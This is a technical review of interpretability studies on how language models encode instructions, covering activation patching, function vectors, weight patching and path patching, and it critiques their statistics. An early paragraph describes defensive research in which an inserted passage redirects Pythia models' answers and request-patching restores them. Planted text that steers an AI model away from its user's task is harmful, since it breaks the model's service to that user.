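Variengien and Winsor summarize the result by saying that middle layers at the last position process the request and late layers retrieve the answer. The sweep doesn't establish the claim about middle layers. A jump from 0 to 1 within one layer suggests that the request arrived more or less complete, and Variengien and Winsor suspect that most of the processing happens at the positions of the question. In a blog post about the work, Variengien prefers to call the last position at the best layer an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer. He cautions against treating the limit layers as places where specific computation happens, because the model may compile the request at earlier positions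 and copy it to the end. The post also gives a stricter count, in which 56 of the 106 combinations exceeded 90%. The researchers separately examined what individual heads and feed-forward blocks do after the interface in Pythia-2.8b.

They also tried request-patching as a defence against prompt injection, where text inside a document diverts the model from its task. Between the story and a question about its city, they inserted a passage designed to make the model name another city. This lowered the accuracy of Pythia-12b to 15.5%, and patching the last position from a single clean prompt raised it to 97.5%. In the smaller Pythia-410m, a different passage lowered accuracy to 0% and patching raised it to 70.5%. The later layers still had access to the inserted text, but the model's output mostly matched the patched request. The defence requires a trusted prompt with the same request, and every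 prompt in the test asked for the city.

In the conference version, Variengien and Winsor (2025) acknowledge that their requests involve only one attribute. Real instructions often have several parts, which can reach the last position at different layers.

### A rule with two parts

Thavarasa and Sukumar separated two parts of the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat": the condition, which is true or false for the number in the prompt, and the mapping from true and false to the two words. The changed-number prompt described earlier alters the condition, and the swapped-rule prompt alters the mapping. Another prompt alters both, so the condition is false but the correct answer is "dog", as in the base prompt.

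The table shows Gemma-3-4B's answers in English after patching the last position of the base run, where the condition is true and the standard rule gives "dog".

| Source prompt | Condition | Source run's answer | After a patch at layers 20–22 | After a patch at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule | true | cat | dog | dog replaced by cat |
| Both changed | false | dog | cat | dog |

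In the last row, both the source run and the base run answer "dog", but a patch at layers 20 to 22 makes the model answer "cat" in 97% to 100% of cases. Request-patching also produces an answer that neither run gives by itself. The patched vector supplies something that makes the condition false, and the later layers apply the base prompt's mapping to it. At layer 23, the patched model gives the source's answer word instead.

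At layer 22, then, the last position reflects the condition but not the mapping, which the model must still get from elsewhere in the prompt. Reporting a single onset layer for the whole rule would hide this difference. The mapping could come from the sentence that states the rule or from the eight worked examples, which also show which word goes with which numbers.

Random vectors and activations from unrelated prompts rarely flipped the answer (about 2% and 4%, with the minimum-probability gate described earlier), so damage alone doesn't explain the flips. The vector at layers 20 to 22 may hold a truth value, as Thavarasa and Sukumar believe, but it could instead hold a copy of the number. The table would be the same if later layers compared that number with 5 and then applied the base prompt's mapping.

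They offer two arguments against this. First, patching along one learned "truth" direction recovered 67% of the effect, compared with 3% for a random direction, but the same direction might separate large numbers from small ones. Second, patching the number's position flipped the answer most often at layers 14 and 15 (83% and 75%) and not at all by layer 20. They infer that the model evaluates the condition at the number and then moves the result to the end. The decline shows that some information has moved, but not that it is the result of the condition. The 83% peak is also puzzling, because the prompts differ only in that digit, so patching it at the embedding should flip every answer. Perhaps the sweep left out the early layers.

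Patching between rules with different thresholds would settle the question. Thavarasa and Sukumar name this test but did not run it. The source could test whether 4 is greater than 3, and the target whether 2 is greater than 5. If the patch carries "true", the target run should answer "dog". If it carries "4", the answer should remain "cat", because 4 is not greater than 5.

A repeat of the main experiment used three models and six languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala. The rules and examples were written in each language, but the numerals and answer words stayed the same. Layer numbers start from zero.

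| Model | Layers in the model | Selected layer for the condition | Answer word takes over at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 21–22 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 27–28 | 29–35, depending on the language |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23–27 | 30 |

For each combination, they selected the layer where the changed-number patch worked best. At that layer, the patch with both changes had to flip at least 60% of answers and the swapped-rule patch at most 20%. Of the 18 combinations, 17 passed. Qwen3-8B in Tamil reached only 57% on the first criterion, but it passed two layers earlier. As they recognize, this selection rule is poorly suited to the purpose, because the changed-number patch alters both the condition and the answer word and so works at every layer from the first stage into the second. Either the swapped-rule patch or the patch with both changes can be used to distinguish the stages. In the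 models with a wider gap between the two stages, the effect of the patch with both changes weakened over several layers, so the change from condition to answer is gradual in those models.

The same weakness affects their check on other conditions, which included whether a number is in the set {2, 3, 5, 7} and whether a letter is a vowel. Patches flipped up to 100% of answers for all five conditions in Gemma-3-4B, but this check used only source prompts with a changed outcome. For two of the conditions, the selected layers were 27 and 29, where the last position already holds the answer word on the original rule. The flip rate of at least 97% for every condition from layer 21 onwards is better evidence, because layer 21 is two layers before the last position switches to the answer word on that rule. A rule with three possible outputs gave clearer support, because the researchers patched from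 all types of source prompt and again found the condition and the answer word at separate depths.

Finally, Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for a general mechanism that routes "true" or "false" to a word. At the layer where the answer word takes over, they trained a small subspace, a set of directions within the activation, so that swapping it between runs would exchange "dog" and "cat". The swap worked perfectly on new items in all three models, but transferred to "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, the same subspace, trained on English prompts, worked almost perfectly in Tamil and Chinese, so it was tied to the answer words and not to the language of the rule. They conclude that testing the condition is modular but that routing, under their probes, is not. However, they searched where the last position already contains a particular word, and a general routing signal is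 unlikely to be there. The positions of the rule and the worked examples, from which the model has to read the mapping, remain unexplored.

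## Whether a summary forms at the end of the instruction

A model could condense an instruction into a summary before it reads the question, or wait until it reads the question to work out what the instruction requires. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the first option eager and the second just-in-time. The causal mask prevents states in the instruction span from depending on the question, but it doesn't guarantee that any single state there holds the whole instruction in a form that later layers can use. A summary is most likely to form at the instruction's last token (the full stop in "Answer in French."), because that is the first position from which attention can reach every word of the instruction.

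### Patching the full stop

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each size comes in three versions. The base model has learned only to predict text, the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) version has also trained on instructions with suitable replies, and the DPO (direct preference optimization) version has trained further on pairs of better and worse replies. Two of the eight tasks use the same adjectives as inputs, and the model gives the comparative in one and the antonym in the other. Another two use the same animals, and the model gives the animal's typical colour in one and says whether it can fly in the other. The remaining four come from BigBench, a public collection of tests, and have the model judge the interpretation of a metaphor, decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no, count objects, or pick the sarcastic one of two statements.

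The experimenters used the filler-token comparison described earlier. They copied the residual stream at the instruction's last token, always a full stop or a colon, into the filler token at the same layer. The rest of the prompt could then attend to that one state but to none of the instruction's words. Their main score was the change in the right answer's reciprocal rank.

They also patched two layers at once. After a patch at layer 3 alone, the filler position starts with the full stop's state but then drifts away from it, because the target run has no instruction words to attend to. A patch at layer 7 alone doesn't affect heads that read the position in earlier layers. Patching both makes the full stop's state available to the question's tokens from layer 4 onwards and corrects the drift at layer 7.

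The table gives the largest average gains in reciprocal rank for the two SFT models. Layer numbers are in brackets and run from 0 to 15 in the 1B model and from 0 to 31 in the 7B model. The published tables list only the ten best configurations per task, so some single-layer entries are upper limits. The table omits pairs that include the final layer, where a patch at this position has no effect.

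| Task | 1B, best single layer | 1B, best pair | 7B, best single layer | 7B, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.14 (3) | 0.14 (3, 14) | at most 0.06 | 0.08 (7, 18) |
| Comparative | 0.08 (0) | 0.07 (0, 14) | 0.12 (8) | 0.13 (6, 8) |
| Colour | at most 0.08 | 0.11 (3, 13) | 0.00 (6) | 0.01 (6, 8) |
| Can it fly | at most 0.02 | 0.05 (3, 7) | 0.02 (0) | 0.06 (0, 13) |

These gains are small. An average gain of 0.14 in reciprocal rank would result if one prompt in seven went from the bottom of the ranking to first place, or if every prompt went from the bottom to seventh. On the BigBench tasks, no patch raised reciprocal rank by more than 0.01 in the two post-trained 1B models, although patching layers 3 and 13 of the SFT model raised the right answer's logit by 3.16 on the metaphor task. In the 7B models, the gains reached 0.14 on the sarcasm task but only 0.05 on metaphors and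 0.01 on indirect replies.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the last token stores sufficient information about the instruction. The results suggest that it stores something useful, at least for adjectives and animals, but "sufficient" seems too strong when the patch so rarely makes the answer the top prediction. Part of the gain may not be specific to the task, because a full stop after almost any instruction could make a short answer more likely. An experimenter could use the paired tasks to check this, by patching the full stop of the colour instruction in front of an animal and seeing whether "yes" and "no" gain as much as they do with the full stop of the flying instruction.

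The experiment also only tests whether patching can restore the instruction's effect, not whether an ordinary run depends on the full stop or uses "antonym" directly. Testing that would require the reverse patch, which overwrites the activations at the full stop in the instructed prompt.

### Pairs of layers that do more together

Bigoulaeva and colleagues' main claim is that the states at different layers are superadditive, which means that patching two of them has at least as much effect as the two separate patches combined:

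$$f(i, j) \ge f(i) + f(j).$$

On the flying task in the 7B SFT model, for example, patching layer 0 alone raises the score by 0.02 and patching layer 13 alone raises it by at most 0.01, but patching both raises it by 0.06, at least twice the sum. Layer 13 therefore adds 0.04 when layer 0 is already patched, compared with at most 0.01 in a sweep of single layers. Each layer's effect depends on the other, as in the AND circuits described earlier, so testing them one at a time understates both.

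They interpret superadditivity as a sign that the states interact nonlinearly inside the model. But reciprocal rank can produce superadditivity even when the patches' effects on the logits add exactly. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 0 and 49 other tokens have logits between 2.5 and 3.5. If each of two patches adds 2 to the answer's logit, either patch alone leaves the answer in 50th place, while both together raise its logit to 4 and put it in first place. Reciprocal rank therefore rises by 0 with either patch alone and by 0.98 with both.

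To show that the inequality holds in general, Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran t-tests on the ten best configurations for each model and task, and they report p-values below 10⁻¹⁹⁸ throughout. These p-values appear to come from an error. The natural test scores each of the 100 prompts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, then asks whether the share $p$ differs from 0.5. The published t-values instead match a comparison with 50:

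$$t = \frac{p - 50}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/99}}.$$

An even split gives a t-value of −985, the closest to zero in the tables. Shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give −4,901 and −4,999, which also appear in the tables. With 50 as the benchmark, every possible result is overwhelmingly significant. For layers 1 and 13 of the base 1B model on the metaphor task, the t-value is −4,999, so the inequality apparently held for one prompt in 100, yet the reported p-value is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁹. For layers 3 and 7 of the 1B SFT model on the flying task, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues single out as an example, the t-value corresponds to either 39 or 62 prompts.

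Choosing the ten best configurations before testing them would bias even a correct test. The 1B model has 120 pairs of layers. If their measured averages had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 120 equally effective pairs would look about 0.025 better than it is. The single-layer scores don't have this inflation, so a pair with no interaction could seem superadditive. The selection can also bias the test against superadditivity, since a pair may make the list only because one of its layers is strong alone. The list also includes single layers, for which the inequality is meaningless. Choosing the pairs on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half would remove the bias from random error, but the result would still apply only to the best pairs.

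The averages in the published tables provide a rough check that doesn't depend on the t-tests. They give a mixed picture.

| Model and task | Layers | Each alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B SFT, can it fly | 0 and 13 | 0.02 and at most 0.01 | at most 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 1B base, can it fly | 5 and 8 | at most 0.05 each | at most 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 7B DPO, comparative | 8 and 9 | 0.11 and 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
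| 1B SFT, antonym | 0 and 3 | 0.13 and 0.14 | 0.27 | at most 0.08 |

In the last two rows, the layers are redundant or interfere with each other. These rows aren't typical either, since both single-layer scores are available only when both layers are strong. But they still contradict the claim that superadditivity holds for all models and tasks.

The inequality is also easy to satisfy when the patches lower the answer's logit. In the base 7B model on antonyms, patching layer 5 lowered it by 6.54, patching layer 7 by 6.58, and patching both by 6.51. The combined effect of −6.51 is greater than the sum of the separate effects, −13.12, so it counts as superadditive, although the obvious explanation is that both patches do the same damage.

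Superadditivity is thus plausible for the flying task, but it hasn't been shown to hold in general. This possibility is still a good reason not to dismiss a position just because no single-layer patch there works.

### Telling instructions apart and choosing a circuit

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also had a language model rephrase each instruction in 200 ways and recorded the state at the full stop ending each version. Using these states, linear probes could distinguish the tasks with more than 98% accuracy. The state at the full stop therefore stores which kind of instruction came before it. Rephrasings of the same instruction often share words such as "colour" or "fly", so the probes may partly rely on this vocabulary. High accuracy also doesn't rule out that the state affects the output nonlinearly, because a probe doesn't show how later layers use the state.

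Because they distrust patching one component at a time, they developed a method that traces paths through the model without changing any activation. In a given run, each neuron in a feed-forward block lets a certain proportion of its input through. Fixing those proportions turns the block into an ordinary matrix, and treating normalization and attention in the same way makes every route from an input token to the output a chain of matrices. For a path $P$ from token $T_i$, with $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the contribution to the logits is

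$$W_U\, P\, W_E\, T_i.$$

There are far too many paths to compute, so from each position they followed only the connection to which a head attended most. They then counted the paths that would each, on their own, rank the right answer among the top 100 tokens. The instruction's last token generally had the most of these paths. If the paths were random, the count should fall steadily along the prompt, because earlier tokens have more possible routes to the output.

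The exception was the flying task, where the first full stop had more high-ranking paths than the last. Its instruction reads "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Bigoulaeva and colleagues suggest that the first sentence is already a complete instruction and that the model tends to use the summary at the end of that sentence. If so, patching the final full stop may have missed the better site, which would help explain why this task had the smallest gain of the four in the 1B SFT model. Patching the first full stop would test this.

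They then recorded which attention heads were in the high-ranking paths from the end of the instruction. In layers 0 to 3, the same heads were active for the comparative, antonym and colour tasks, but in later layers they differed. For the flying task, the pattern at the first full stop resembled the one at the end of the colour instruction, while the pattern at the last full stop did not. They conclude that a common mechanism builds the summary and that the summary then determines which circuit solves the task.

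The second half of this conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A path counts only if it promotes the right answer, and the right answers differ between tasks, so different late heads would appear on the list even if the summary selected nothing. Counting paths is also a poor way to find summaries, because each path begins with a token's own embedding. Information that the full stop collects from "antonym" is therefore counted under "antonym", and the instruction can affect the full stop's own count only through the attention choices and the proportions fixed along the way. Memory limits also restricted the path analysis to the 1B models. One could test whether the summary selects a circuit by patching the antonym summary into the comparative prompt and checking whether the later heads change to those of the antonym task.

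### Summaries that appear only before the answer

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. Their prompts contained no instruction, so the model had to infer the task from up to 32 worked examples, each with a "Q:" line and an "A:" line. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and reported that the main findings also held in Qwen3 models.

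Researchers took the residual stream at the last colon of a prompt with examples, just before the answer, and patched it into the last colon of a prompt with no examples, at whichever middle layer worked best. The patched model could do most of the 14 simple tasks, and did them better when the source prompt contained more examples. The exceptions were two counting tasks, where even with 32 examples in the source prompt, the patch recovered less than half of the accuracy that the model reached with the examples in view.

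The same procedure had near-zero accuracy on most tasks when applied to the other tokens of the format, such as "Q" and the colon after it. Yet linear probes could identify the task nearly perfectly from all of these tokens, and their accuracy stayed high when Li and colleagues compared only tasks with a shared vocabulary. They infer that the model stays sensitive to the task throughout the prompt but doesn't form a representation that can transfer the task until just before it answers.

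The difference in prompts could explain much of the apparent conflict. An instruction states the task and then ends, which gives the model a natural place to summarize it. A list of examples has no such place, and the model needs the task only at the colons where an answer is due. The closest equivalent to the full stop in Li and colleagues' prompts is the final "Q:", which comes between the last example and the new question.

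The studies also used different metrics. Li and colleagues measured exact-answer accuracy, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured reciprocal rank. A patch that moves the right answer from 100th to 10th place raises reciprocal rank by 0.09, more than most entries in the first table, but leaves accuracy unchanged. Li and colleagues also patched only one layer at a time, and they acknowledge that patching several might reveal more. The flying task suggests that single-layer patches at "Q:" could have missed a state that has an effect only when several layers are patched together.

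One of their additional experiments partly reconciles the two accounts. Patching the state at the colon after "Q" into the last colon of the other prompt partly restored the task. This state forms before the model processes the new question, so it already contained some usable information about the task. Patching it into its original position had almost no effect, perhaps because later layers don't use task information from that position. A model could therefore store a task early and use it only at the end. The representation can also be "just-in-time" without depending on the particular question, since Li and colleagues extracted it with unrelated questions in place of the real ones.

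When a task had several parts, such as one operation on the first word and another on the second, the state at the last colon supported only the first part. Representations of the later parts appeared at the commas before the corresponding answers, although patching the commas alone did not fully restore those parts. Something similar may happen in the input with the flying instruction, with a summary forming after each sentence instead of a single one at the end.

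Neither experiment compared the two sites on the same prompt. An experimenter could give one model an instruction and a question, patch pairs of layers at the full stop and at the last position, and measure accuracy as well as rank. If overwriting the full stop alone also stopped the model from following the instruction, it would have to be using an early summary there.

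## Attention heads that carry the instruction, and what training changes

Wherever a summary of the instruction forms, attention heads have to carry that information to the last position before the model can answer. Patching the residual stream shows when the information arrives, but not which heads carry it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure for finding such heads when a prompt conveys the task through worked examples. The procedure produces a single vector that makes the model perform a task the prompt doesn't mention. Davidson and colleagues adapted the procedure to instructions.

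### Building a function vector

The experimenter first collects instructed prompts that the model answers correctly, such as "Answer in French. The opposite of hot is" and the same prompt with "big" or "old" in place of "hot". For each head, they average its output at the last position. With $a_{\ell j}(p)$ for the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$, and $P_t$ for the set of prompts for task $t$, the average is

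$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

The answers "froid", "petit" and "jeune" differ between prompts, so the average mostly loses them and keeps the instruction, which all the prompts share.

Next, the experimenter runs the model on an uninformative prompt $\tilde p$, such as "Birds sing loudly. The opposite of hot is", and replaces one head's output with its average from the instructed prompts. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

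$$s_{\ell j} = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\ \mathrm{do}(a_{\ell j} = \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})\big) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

This is a restoring patch that uses an average in place of the activation from one source prompt. After averaging the scores over many prompts and tasks, the experimenter keeps the top-ranked heads as a set $\mathcal{A}$ and adds up their average outputs for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}.$$

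This sum is the function vector. The experimenter finally adds it to the residual stream at the last position of a bare query, "The opposite of hot is", after one chosen layer. If the model answers "froid", the vector has supplied the task. Every task uses the same set of heads, but the vector varies by task because the heads' average outputs differ.

Todd and colleagues took prompts with worked examples and shuffled the answers among the examples to make them uninformative. They kept ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. Over six tasks, including antonyms and translation into French, adding a vector built from those heads to queries without examples raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised it only to 9.5%, so selecting heads made a large difference. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a vector from 100 of its 5,120 heads raised accuracy from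 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten worked examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

The vector had little effect in late layers, so Todd and colleagues infer that it triggers computations in the layers that follow rather than acting directly on the output. The vector can also override the surrounding text. When they added the antonym vector to sentences of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced an antonym within five tokens 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the vector.

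### From worked examples to instructions

Davidson and colleagues used 50 of the same datasets, with simple tasks such as translating a word, forming a plural or picking the fruit from a list. They used a large Llama model to generate about 200 short instructions and 200 longer ones from worked examples of each task. For each model they studied, they chose the five instructions that worked best and averaged the head outputs over 20 successful prompts per instruction. They focused on the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and also tested smaller and older Llama models and four OLMo-2 models.

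A prompt without examples has no answers to shuffle for a baseline. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced the instruction with three kinds of text, all matched to it in probability and at least roughly in length. The first was a string of tokens, each about as probable under the model as the corresponding token in the instruction. For "Create an opposing term", one such string was "Success bearings line example". The second was a fragment of Wikipedia text, such as "Based in Toledo ,". The third was an instruction for a different task, such as "Provide the plural version".

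Like the comparison with "Answer in German", the last baseline should favour heads that signal which task to do. Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over all three baselines because the top heads barely differed between them. So few of the top heads seem to respond only to the presence of a command on these tasks, though averaging would hide any smaller difference.

The researchers summed the outputs of 20 heads and added the resulting vector about a third of the way through the model. In the best models, this raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. The post-trained 3B and 8B models average 83% and 85% with the five best instructions in the prompt, so the vector doesn't fully replace the instruction. The main exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the vector after layer 11 had little effect and layer 15 worked best. Instruction vectors did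 poorly in prompts with shuffled examples, where vectors built from examples did well.

Individual heads had very small scores. In the post-trained 8B model, inserting the average output of one of the top 20 instruction heads raised the probability of the right answer by 0.7 percentage points on average. Probability gains and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but a vector that raises accuracy by tens of points probably depends on the heads acting together. Scoring heads one at a time could therefore miss those that are useful only in combination, as in the AND circuits described earlier.

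### Instructions and examples use different heads, mostly

Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from worked examples for the same tasks and compared the two sets of 20 heads. The table gives the overlap in the four main models. The last two columns, calculated from their published scores, show how well each set does in the other setting, as a share of the score that setting's own top heads achieve.

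| Model | Heads in the model | Shared heads, out of 20 | Instruction heads tested on examples | Example heads tested on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 672 | 7 | 21% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 672 | 7 | 16% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1,024 | 4 | 23% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 1,024 | 4 | 25% | 28% |

Most of the heads differ, but an overlap of four or seven is far above chance, because two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average. The cut-off at 20 may also understate the overlap, since a head that ranks 18th for instructions and 22nd for examples counts as different. Davidson and colleagues conclude from the differences that the two ways of presenting a task don't produce a common representation, but their phrase elsewhere, "partly overlapping mechanisms", describes the result better.

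In these four models, the top 20 example heads had average scores 2.2 to 4.8 times those of the top 20 instruction heads. The gap narrowed further down the ranking, and among the top 100 heads in the OLMo-2 models, the median score was higher for instructions. Davidson and colleagues take this to mean that the model spreads instructions over more heads than examples. This spread could also explain why a 20-head vector recovers only part of an instruction's effect.

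They also found that a vector made from the instruction heads' outputs on worked examples usually worked better than one made from the example heads' outputs on instructions. They infer that instructions rely on heads that play a minor role for examples, while the heads that matter for examples are less useful for instructions. As evidence, they report that the instruction heads raise the right answer's probability by 0.29 to 0.41 percentage points on examples, compared with 0.10 to 0.27 points for the example heads on instructions.

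That comparison doesn't account for top heads having larger effects on examples in general. When effects are measured relative to each setting's own top heads, as in the last two columns of the table, the asymmetry reverses in all four models. The accuracy results are still in the direction Davidson and colleagues describe. However, the better of the two mixed vectors also used activations from worked examples. Those activations may be stronger, so the advantage may not come from the choice of heads.

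Another test added both vectors to the same query, which usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. The gain could come from each vector containing something the other lacked, or from a larger push in the same direction. To check this, a control added the same vector twice. In some models and settings, this did about as well as adding both vectors. It compared less well when the best layer was chosen for each model, or when a vector was tested in the other kind of prompt. Part of the benefit therefore comes from strength alone, and the experiment doesn't establish how much comes from the two vectors containing different information.

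### What adding a vector leaves open

When the sum of a few heads' outputs makes a model perform a task, those outputs contain enough information to specify the task, and later layers can use that information. The effect depends on which heads are summed, because in a control, vectors from the lowest-scoring heads left accuracy at the level of the bare query.

A successful restoring patch doesn't show that the model depends on these heads when it reads an actual instruction. Davidson and colleagues only inserted or added activations and never removed the heads' contribution from an instructed run.

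Adding the vector also changes when the heads' outputs arrive. The heads in the set belong to different layers and normally write to the residual stream one after another, but the vector adds all their outputs at once after a single layer. And because the vector is an average, it can't represent anything a head does only for certain questions. If a head responded to "Answer in French" by looking up the French word for "cold", averaging over many questions would lose that word and might keep only a general tendency towards French vocabulary.

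The number of heads needed also varies. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors from worked examples on 11 tasks in a much larger collection of models. With settings close to the original ones, the vector reached 90% of the accuracy of five worked examples in 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over the number of heads, the layer and the vector's strength raised that share to 52%, which is generous because it takes the best of many settings on a test set of 50 words.

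In Mistral-7B, the vector for naming a country's capital had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Da Silva and colleagues treat this as evidence against the assumption that a few heads hold the task. They seem right, at least for that model and task. Their experiments don't cover instructions, but Davidson and colleagues found that instructions are more spread out, which gives no reason to expect smaller sets of heads for them.

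### What changes after post-training

Instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in most base models. The OLMo-2 family shows when the improvement occurs, because its developers released a version after each stage of training. The vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimization, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

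In OLMo-2, post-training hardly changed how often the model performed the task, though it made the instruction's effect easier to capture in a vector from 20 heads. With the five best instructions in the prompt, the base model reaches 82% accuracy and the final version 84%. The difference is larger in the older Llama-2-7B, where the figures are 58% and 77%. These results suggest that following instructions does not require post-training for these tasks, although Davidson and colleagues describe it as an ability that does.

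In the base Llama models, the heads that appeared only in the instruction set were on average several layers deeper than the example heads, but after post-training the two groups were at nearly the same depth. The number of shared heads stayed the same, as did the similarity between their outputs on instructions and on examples, so Davidson and colleagues suspect that post-training builds a separate mechanism for instructions and leaves the one for examples unchanged.

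To test whether the later layers had also changed, researchers added each post-trained model's instruction vector to the corresponding base model. In three base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose almost to the level that the same vector produced in the post-trained version. These base models could evidently perform the task once given the vector, which suggests that training changed how the model produces it. In the Llama-3.2 models, however, the transferred vector had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Base Llama-3.2-3B does respond to its own instruction vectors, so its post-trained version may represent tasks differently.

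### Patching activations and patching weights

Even a successful transfer doesn't show which parameters training changed to produce the signal. A head's output depends on its own weights and on what earlier layers wrote to the positions it reads. Training may therefore have changed the heads in a function vector, or those heads may only be passing on the effect of changes in earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same instructed prompt.

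In cross-model activation patching, the source run uses the tuned model and the target run uses the base model. The experimenter copies the activation of one component $c$ from the first into the second. In weight patching, the experimenter copies that component's weights $\theta_c$ instead and lets the base model compute everything from the prompt as usual. If $F$ measures how strongly the model represents the instruction, the two effects are

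$$E_{\text{act}}(c) = \frac{F\big(\text{base} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_c = a_c^{\text{tuned}})\big) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}, \qquad E_{\text{wt}}(c) = \frac{F\big(\text{base with } \theta_c^{\text{tuned}}\big) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}.$$

A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose that obeying "Answer in French" requires a neuron in layer 3 that marks "French" as part of a command and an attention head in layer 15 that copies this mark to the last position. The base model ignores the instruction, and the tuned model obeys it. The table shows which patches would make the base model obey, depending on what training changed.

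| Training changed | Neuron's activation | Head's activation | Neuron's weights | Head's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the neuron | yes | yes | yes | no |
| only the head | no | yes | no | yes |
| both, and the model needs both changes | no | yes | no | no |

Patching the head's activation works in every row because that activation already includes the effect of any earlier change. Activation patching shows where the signal takes effect. Patching the head's weights works only if training changed the head and everything else the head needs was already there. In the last row, no single weight patch works, so a low weight-patching score doesn't prove that training didn't change a component.

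### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

Sun and colleagues applied both methods to six instructions about the form of a reply, such as writing in capital letters, avoiding commas or adding a title. They left out other instructions from the same benchmark for which their measure was unreliable. To compute $F$, they averaged the difference between the tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction, then measured how closely a run's state aligned with that direction at one layer. They picked the layer where adding the direction to the base model best restored the requested behaviour, which was layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B.

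For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching picked out heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, whereas weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two sets. Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training stored the ability in the early neurons, and that the middle heads collect and route their output.

Further interventions fit this account. Disabling a few of the heads found by activation patching made the tuned model obey much less often, but moving those heads' weights into the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Moving the early neurons' weights recovered much more. This comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they were selected by the same operation that the recovery test uses. The small recovery from the heads' weights is more informative than the larger one from the neurons, and it matches the first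 row of the table.

Sun and colleagues also traced which early neurons supply the top heads. On average, about 35% of the neurons traced from a head were also on the weight-patching list, ranging from 25% to 51% across instructions in the 3B model. That model has more than 200,000 neurons, so the overlap is too large to be due to chance. But both rankings multiply the change in a neuron's weights by an estimate of how sensitive the model is to it, so neurons that training changed a lot would tend to rank highly in both.

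The method may also undercount heads. In the Llama-3 models, several heads share the same key and value weights, so Sun and colleagues moved only a head's query and output weights. A head that began to follow instructions because training changed its keys or values would therefore score too low. The rankings of individual neurons are also less certain in larger models. Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours in the 3B model, while a gradient-based shortcut took six seconds. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in that model, but on only about half in the 8B and 13B models.

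Weight patching can find only the parameters that training changed. If the base model already had a neuron that responds to commands, and post-training didn't change it, transplanting its weights would have no effect, even if the tuned model depended on it. The base models in Davidson and colleagues' study followed simple instructions fairly well, so some of the parameters behind instruction following probably existed before post-training, and weight patching would miss them.

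## Path patching from the instruction to the answer

The heads in a function vector could raise the logit of "froid" directly, or they could pass the instruction to later heads that determine the word. Patching a whole head can't distinguish these cases, because everything downstream receives the altered output. Path patching changes only what one component, the sender, contributes to the input of another, the receiver.

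The two methods can even give opposite results on whether a head helps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the name-copying head L9H6 from GPT-2 small slightly improved the logit difference. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) changed only what the same head sends directly to the output, and the logit difference fell sharply. Later heads probably compensate when the head's entire output changes, but path patching holds them fixed.

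### Four runs for one connection

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace the circuit for the John and Mary name task. Applied to an instruction, their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the instructed prompt $p^+$ and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the uninstructed prompt $p^-$ and save the sender's output.
3. Run $p^+$ again with the sender set to its output on $p^-$ and every other head held at its output on $p^+$. Recompute the feed-forward blocks and normalization, and save the query, key or value that the receiver would now compute.
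4. Run $p^+$ a last time with only that query, key or value replaced. Recompute everything after it and measure the logit difference.

For a sender $s$ and the query $q_r$ of a receiver $r$, the effect of the path is

$$\mathrm{PE}_{s \to r} = Y(p^+) - Y\big(p^+ \mid \mathrm{do}(q_r = \tilde q_r)\big), \qquad \tilde q_r = q_r\big(p^+ \mid \mathrm{do}(s = s(p^-),\ h = h(p^+)\ \text{for every other head } h)\big).$$

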